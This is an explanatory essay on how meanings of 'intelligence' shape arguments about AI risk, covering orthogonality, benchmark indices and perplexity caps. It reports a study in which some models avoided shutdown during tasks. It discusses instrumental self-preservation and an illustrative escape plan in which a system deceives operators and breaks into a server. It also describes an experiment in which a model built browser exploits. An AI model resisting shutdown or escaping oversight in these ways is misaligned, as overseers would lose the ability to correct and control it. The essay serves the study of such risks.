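# Definitions of intelligence and the analysis of risk from AI

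## Where the word "intelligence" enters the case for danger from AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that requires thought when people do it. Since the early years of the computer, some scientists and philosophers have argued that such machines could one day escape human control, possibly causing human extinction. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised this concern. Critics have disputed nearly every part of the argument, including the meaning of its central word, "intelligence." The word can mean a score on a test, skill at predicting text, the ability to reach goals in many settings, or the fit between an agent and its surroundings, and some writers apply it to whole groups. An objection to the argument may succeed under one of these meanings and fail under another.

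### How current systems work

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, until the network has learned the patterns in the data.

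*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such a system in stages. In pretraining, they run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word of a passage. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad information but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then refine the base model. A central method is reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones. The reward can depend on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also write out intermediate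 steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, so it can take many actions in a row towards a goal. Users often state the goal in ordinary language. The argument about loss of control mainly concerns agents, because it depends on what a system does to pursue its goal, which may not be the goal its developers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that was trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

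### The argument in four steps

The standard argument runs as follows.

1. It is feasible to build AI that is far more intelligent than people.
2. AI of that kind would gain decisive influence over the world.
3. Its goals could be almost anything.
4. People could therefore lose control of it, perhaps for good.

In the first step of the argument, intelligence is a quantity that machines and people both have, so one can have much more of it than the other. The top of this scale is usually called superintelligence. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which applies the term to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom leaves open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would have conscious experience. A chess program that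 beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it excels in only one domain. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's view that a further set of profound issues arises only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

The second step treats intelligence as a source of power. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that superintelligent systems might decide to end human existence and that, "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, writes more cautiously that the first superintelligence could obtain a decisive advantage and shape the future to its preferences. Many who accept this step also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI that designs better AI rapidly pulls ahead. The definition of superintelligence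 does not guarantee this power, since a person can be more intelligent than everyone else in an organization and still have no say in how it is run. The step therefore needs its own supporting argument.

In the third step, intelligence varies independently of goals. The fourth step does not contain the word, but it depends on the idea that people would find it hard to control entities more intelligent than themselves, which is the reason Müller and Cannon report for expecting a loss of control. They reduce the argument to two premises, one about superintelligence beyond human control and one about goals, and object that the two use "intelligence" in different senses.

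### Any goal, and what most goals have in common

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports step three. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Under this thesis, a very capable machine could aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make paperclips. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

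Bostrom's thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, and by stipulation it excludes insight into which goals are worth having. He illustrates this limit with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly, which is all the thesis means by "intelligence".

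*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. Classical decision theory builds in this assumption by treating what an agent knows and what it prefers as independent variables. The objection may be fair for the systems people are likely to build, but the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to install. The objection therefore bears more on how probable step three is for real systems than on whether the thesis is true.

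An agent that could have almost any goal might have a harmless one, so the argument for danger also relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which is also in Bostrom's paper. It holds that some intermediate aims improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. A modest goal doesn't remove the reason to acquire more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to check its count again, provided it gives up nothing it cares about by doing so. Intelligence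 also matters here because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such reasons.

How much instrumental convergence predicts is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first does not establish the second, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The risk argument needs the third claim, which is far stronger than the second. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalizes the idea in decision theory and finds some truth in it. He doubts its use for prediction, because one often cannot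 rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, but he makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Step two of the risk argument describes such agents, so his objection weakens the argument only where step two does not hold.

Shutdown experiments give some evidence about actual models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models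 by explaining how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad concludes that such results show shutdown resistance in some situations but provide little evidence about cases where catastrophe is at stake, which no one tested. Because the models had been told to complete a task, it is hard to tell whether they have a general tendency to self-preservation or were confused about which instruction took priority.

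### The argument without the word

The case for danger can be made without the word "intelligence". Thorstad presents the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version as six claims about the period to 2070. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI, and there will be strong incentives to do so. "Aligned" systems, which have the goals people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. This power-seeking will grow until humanity is powerless, and that will be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

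Bengio and colleagues also do without the word "intelligence". They define loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This requires systems to have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. They list capabilities such as deception, persuasion, evading oversight, long-range planning and self-replication, and define them only by observable outputs and their effects. Both versions of the argument would therefore stand even if "intelligence" had no clear meaning. Rewording the argument does not remove the difficulty in step two, though, because "powerful" in Carlsmith's first claim already includes the influence that the four-step argument tries to derive.

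### Realism and pluralism

The meaning of "intelligence" divides people who argue about risk from AI, even if the argument for danger can be made without the word. One explanation, from *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025), is that researchers hold unstated views of what intelligence is, and that these views shape what they see in the same data.

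Intelligence realism, in their account, holds that intelligence is a single universal computational process in every system, that science can discover this process, and that one can meaningfully rank systems such as dolphins, people and programs by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralism denies all three claims. It holds that there are many processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only within its own ecological and evolutionary context, and that comparing "intelligence" across systems is impossible or meaningless.

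Desert ants are one of their test cases. An ant finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled, a method that would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Pluralists conclude that there is no universally best way to navigate. Realists reply that ants and people solve one abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that the shared "problem" exists only in the observer's description. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and they suggest that other properties then become more useful to study, including danger to other agents.

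The two views are ends of a spectrum. Someone may believe in a universal process and still test systems one domain at a time, because no universal measure is practical yet. The reverse is also possible. The table condenses part of Oldenburg and colleagues' rubric for placing a researcher on the spectrum. In the table, a "benchmark" is a fixed set of tasks on which people score and compare AI systems.

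| | Realist | Intermediate | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | One score across domains | Scores by domain, with an overall ranking | Separate tests, no total |
| Steady gains as models grow | Convergence on general intelligence | Progress, with gaps | Better fit to particular benchmarks |
| Failures | Engineering problems; more scale or data needed | Some architectural, some fundamental | Fundamental mismatches |
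| Risks in focus | General AI | Existential and near-term risks | Near-term risks in specific contexts |

They argue that realism naturally leads people to worry about a superintelligent agent with one coherent set of goals, to look for alignment methods that work everywhere, and to regulate AI by its general capability. Pluralism leads people to worry about many specialised systems in different settings, and to put more weight on biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation than on hypothetical superintelligence. It also leads them to propose safeguards and rules for each area of use.

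They support these links with arguments and examples from published work, not with a survey of researchers. The links are not logically strict. A pluralist who refuses to combine persuasion, hacking and planning into one quantity can still fear a system that is better than people at each of them. A realist can doubt step three, for instance because of the Kantian view that greater rationality brings better moral understanding.

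A survey on a related question suggests that beliefs other than those about intelligence explain much of the disagreement over AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts about statements on AI risk and found two clusters of opinion, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and one that regards it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents disagreed even though they all worked from one definition of advanced AI, as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Asked on a five-point scale whether people can always turn off AI that behaves badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Respondents also differed in how well they knew the relevant concepts, and 63% of the whole sample had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence. Only about a tenth of those invited replied,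 and Field did not ask respondents what they took intelligence to be, so realism and pluralism may still play some part.

### When a definition matters

A new definition of intelligence matters to the assessment of risk from AI only if adopting it changes whether a premise of the argument for danger is true, how probable some outcome is, what people should watch, or how they should respond. A definition can be an improvement in philosophy or biology without changing any of these.

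Arguments over what counts as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability, often make no difference to the analysis of risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a system might be a national security concern and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. Similarly, whether a model with expert knowledge of virology qualifies may depend on whether the definition includes physical dexterity. Under either definition, the model could give the same help to someone making a pathogen, and the same tests would reveal this and the same safeguards would limit it. The choice of definition would have consequences only where a law or contract uses the label as a trigger.

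The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose dividing intelligence into capability and power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they complain that the "slippery" concept of intelligence has clouded reasoning about advanced AI. Once capability and power are separated, step two no longer follows from step one by definition. A highly capable system might have little power if its operators give it no access to money, networks or critical machinery, so the probability of decisive influence depends partly on what they allow. Besides test scores, it then matters how the system is deployed. Bengio and colleagues name the relevant features: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it has permission to take. Restricting these becomes a remedy alongside limiting capability. Experiments can address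 whether a sufficiently capable system could get round the restrictions by persuading its operators or breaking into other machines.

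## Intelligence as a score on tests

The narrowest definition of intelligence ties it to test results. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." He admitted that the everyday word means much more, and he thought his colleagues should have picked a technical term instead, but he considered this definition the only rigorous starting point until further observation allowed a wider one.

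This definition has empirical support, although it sounds empty. When a large group of people takes two different intelligence tests, they rank in roughly the same order on both. Children's scores improve until adolescence, but the children mostly keep their rank among others of their age.

### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. To explain this, he suggested that every result depends partly on a general factor, which he called *g*, and partly on an ability specific to that test. A test's "loading" is its correlation with *g*. If the specific abilities are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

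The table below uses invented figures that fit this idea perfectly. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other at all.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

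Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory reproduce every entry. Vocabulary and arithmetic, for example, correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the differences between people on that test) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%, or 57.5% on average. One number per person thus summarises a little over half of the variation, and the rest is specific to the individual tests. Boring did not square the correlation, so he read 60% as meaning 60% intelligence and 40% special ability. By the usual reckoning, a correlation of 60% accounts for only 36% of the variance.

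The pattern in the table can arise even if people have no single general ability corresponding to *g*, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind contains ten thousand small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random selection of them: 81% for vocabulary, 64% for arithmetic, 49% for puzzles and 36% for memory. Any two tests will share some skills by chance, and the correlations will be almost exactly those in the table. We therefore can't use the correlations to decide between Spearman's explanation and Thomson's.

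Boring believed in the common factor but warned against forgetting the special abilities. He compared intelligence to the power that drives a machine, which does nothing without a machine to drive. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the army's tests, and he did not doubt the surgeons' value. A maze measures some special ability in an animal, but Boring would not count it as a test of intelligence until someone had shown that it correlates with the common factor. An AI system that does well on a human IQ test raises the same difficulty, because the correlations that give the test its meaning come from people.

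### Building an index for AI

Researchers who want a common factor for AI first have to deal with missing data. No model has taken every benchmark, and old models mostly took different ones from new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined the scattered results into one scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and relates them by a formula:

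expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. More capable models should score higher, along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. An algorithm searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Nobody decides beforehand which benchmarks are hard. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

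The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

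| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For WeirdML at 150, the exponent is 0.08 × (150 − 145.4), or about 0.37, which the formula turns into 59%.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release, the record in November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which use a chain of thought. Models without one have gained 6 points a year. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's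 only in late 2025, so the industry-wide trend reflects one company's acceleration at a time.

A score of 174 on the index means nothing on its own. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and advises people to compare only the differences between models' scores. Those differences are also uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, but the probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%.

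### Is there a general factor across models?

An index of this kind is useful only if models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, and they are closely correlated. Ho and colleagues found that the one-number model accounted for 71% of the variance on average among benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% among those with more than 40. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits a one-factor model to another collection of results. The median correlation between fitted and actual scores was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.70, equivalent to about 77% and 49% of the variance. All these figures somewhat overstate how well a single factor predicts scores, because the researchers estimated each model's capability from the same scores they then compared with the predictions.

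Some of the remaining variation also has a pattern. Ho and colleagues mention that Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found two components that explained most of the variance. The first was close to their capability number. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models, with strong coding and weak vision and mathematics.

The way AI models are developed could produce the first component, a general factor, even if the abilities inside each model had little in common. In a sample of children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would be strongly correlated because all three increase with age. The AI models in these samples also differ in something like age. Newer ones usually have more computing power and better training methods behind them, and Ho and colleagues found that capability grows roughly in proportion to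 the logarithm of training compute. Developers also train on overlapping collections of text and work towards many of the same benchmarks.

Comparing models of about the same age removes part of this effect, and the profiles then look less alike. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra (Epoch later raised its estimate to 169) and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

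It may not matter much for forecasting whether the general factor lies inside the models or in how companies build them. If extra computing power raises every score together, the next large model will probably be better at hacking as well as at algebra. The difference matters more for prevention. If abilities rise together only because developers train for all of them, a developer could leave out one dangerous subject and keep the rest. Leaving out a subject would work less well if the abilities all depended on one underlying capacity.

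### How quickly tests wear out

The index formula helps explain why benchmarks soon stop being useful. At 14 points a year, the best models need only about eleven months to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on one with WeirdML's slope. Above 80%, scores bunch together and no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, which researchers call saturation.

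Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the life cycle of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from astronomy to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

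Models have reached high scores on harder tests in less time. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 then reached 88% on a revised version, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% for that model in September 2026. Less than a year earlier, Ho and colleagues had estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected that their difficulty estimates were too high. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data can't show whether a test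 is slightly too hard or far too hard.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law, appeared in early 2025. According to Lee, the best score was 13.4% at its release and 44.7% in April 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2, but the model used tools, so the comparison with earlier scores is inexact. The testing company Artificial Analysis now uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond, on which Fable 5.2 ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

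On a test without a maximum score, saturation makes the result less certain. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set could do little to establish an upper limit on its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight hours or to twenty. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to measure how long tasks take people, so one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

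### Whether a test measures what people say it measures

A new test on which models score well below the maximum could still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality, or "construct", that people say it measures. Boring's definition avoids the problem by equating intelligence with what the tests measure, but the problem returns when anyone uses a score to predict something else, such as how well a model would do a job or carry out a cyberattack.

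One way to check a score is to see whether it predicts a result that wasn't used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues checked their capability index this way against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tried it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Most single benchmarks accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. This is good evidence that the index captures something broader than any one test. But METR's tasks are also well-defined software problems with checkable answers, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

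Lee lists features of real workplaces that such tests leave out: one task depends on another, other people are involved, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

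Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality being tested. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively than other developers. Scores can be too low as well, because they depend on the prompt, tools and computing time that testers provide. A poor setup can hide a capability that a determined user would find.

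These problems also affect tests of dangerous knowledge. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that the best model scores 81% in chemistry and 88% in biology, compared with 43% and 61% for human experts. The Lab thinks that such tests reward wide recall across a whole field more than the ability to do science, so the chemistry scores don't show that the model is twice as good at chemistry as a chemist. Wide recall might still be useful to someone with a laboratory and bad intentions, but the score alone doesn't show how useful.

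### Strange intelligence

Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the reverse. A single index can't reproduce both patterns, because it puts all capabilities and difficulties on one scale. The Policy Lab therefore gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one, and this version was far better than the single index at predicting scores left out of the fitting. It put the best models of August 2026 above every human group on scientific knowledge and about level with skilled non-specialists on long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles, the best models probably beat the average person but not the experts, though four of the ten runs put them below the average person. All these placements are rough, because the data filled only 6% of the grid of test-takers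 and benchmarks.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't, whether in its results or in how it reaches them. AI is likely to be strange because its architecture and history are so unlike those of any animal. It mixes superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single subject. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", by which he seems to mean a similar pattern.

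Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the linear model, in which AI climbs one scale from narrow ability through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as that capacity across a wide range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. One formula might give a system an overall intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. For example, Astra scores higher than Fable 5.1 overall, but someone who cares mainly about software could just as correctly rank Fable first.

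One test result therefore shows little about general ability. A high IQ score in a language model does not establish the broad competence that tends to accompany it in people. Failures are equally unreliable evidence. Researchers have made image classifiers mislabel photographs by altering the images in ways people can't see, and critics concluded that the classifiers had learned nothing deep. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in which classifiers responded consistently to real features of the images that people don't perceive. People also fall for optical illusions, and this doesn't prove that they lack general intelligence.

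The argument is convincing against precise rankings of very different minds, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. If one system is better than another at everything, it scores higher however the abilities are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to this kind of comparison, since it covers virtually all domains and doesn't mention a total score. A system's abilities can also all improve while remaining uneven, so even the weakest abilities of a later system may be above the human level.

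Recent results mostly fit that pattern. The Policy Lab found the best models improving on all three abilities it could forecast, with no sign of slowing down. Its method assumes that each new release in a family probably improves on the last, so part of this agreement comes from the method. Even so, the month after its analysis, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series of puzzles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture. They may be right, but a few remaining advantages would be little comfort if they were in skills like manual dexterity and AI was better at strategy.

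### What scores reveal about danger

A large rise in a broad index is a reason to expect that a model has improved at most things people test, and probably at some things they don't. But the index doesn't directly measure particular dangers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, lists five areas covered by the benchmarks behind Epoch's index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. The list doesn't include deception or persuasion, two of the capabilities that matter most for loss of control. Epoch keeps a separate index for cyber capabilities, with many tests that the general one leaves out. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general score and still be very capable in its own field. A model trained only to design viruses, for example, might score low on the general index.

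An index also lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, which may not match how harm happens. For example, a plan to escape human control might require a system to deceive its operators, break into a server and earn money. If the system has a 90% chance of managing each of the first two and a 10% chance of managing the third, its average is 63%, but it completes the plan only about 8% of the time, assuming the steps are independent. If the weak ability improves to 90%, the average rises to 90% and the chance of completing the plan rises to 73%, a ninefold increase. Here the unevenness of strange intelligence protects people until the weak ability improves, and the average is a poor guide to when that will happen. Unevenness offers no protection against harms that need only one ability, such as expert help with making a pathogen.

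Testing for the dangerous act itself avoids some of these problems. Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, and had it work out attacks from them in an offline environment. It built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might change that. The experiment shows what GLM 5.3 can do when told to attack a browser. Neither this test nor an index score shows whether a model would do so without being told, which depends on the model's goals.

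## Intelligence as prediction, and the proposal to cap it

Developers also measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and this measure stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. Some researchers think skill at prediction is the core of intelligence, or at least the source of a language model's other abilities. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, drew on this view to propose that AI developers agree on limits to how well their models may predict, and keep to each limit until they have better ways to monitor what the models do.

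### Prediction and compression

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The score for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% scores 0.69 and a probability of 5% scores 3.0. The average over all N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

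loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, or pretraining loss if they measure it before any later training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

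A good predictor is also a good compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model, and the sender wants to transmit a file in as few bits (ones and zeros) as possible. Both copies compute the same probabilities for the next token, so the sender and receiver can agree on short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. The best code for a token with probability p is about −log₂ p bits long, which is one bit for a probability of a half and three bits for an eighth. The length of the compressed file is therefore the model's total loss converted to bits, plus a small overhead. At a loss of 0.99 each token takes 1.43 bits on average, and at 0.76 it takes 1.10, so the better predictor makes the file 23% smaller. A compression program also makes predictions in effect, since using a three-bit code for a token amounts to giving it a probability of one eighth.

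The case for treating prediction as intelligence is that text records the results of many kinds of thinking. A model can't reliably give a high probability to the answer to an unfamiliar arithmetic problem without doing something equivalent to the arithmetic. Keeping track of what a program does helps a model predict the program's next line. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques for building AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

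*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) connects loss to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's writing from a person's. It shows that minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising how long the machine lasts before the judge detects it. Even a perfect predictor has some loss on human text, because people are not fully predictable. When a judge reads human text and considers whether the model wrote it, each token provides evidence against the model equal, on average, to the gap between the model's loss and a perfect predictor's loss. If the gap is 0.1, the judge needs about 46 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the model, since ln 100 is about 4.6, and a gap of 0.01 raises this to about 460 tokens.

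But imitating people perfectly is a much higher standard than being useful or dangerous. Liu calculated that scaling up a GPT model until it wrote human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that, less than three years later, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof doesn't have to read like a human paper to be correct, and developers had since added training that rewards correct answers instead of imitation.

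Loss also depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two options. The first picks the right one 80% of the time and always assigns its choice a probability of 95%. The second is right 75% of the time and always assigns its choice 70%. The first model's loss is 0.64 and the second's is 0.57, because the first model's confident mistakes add heavily to its loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that a more confident model scores better on perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

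### The proposed limits

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and the loss of an unreleased internal model was lower still.

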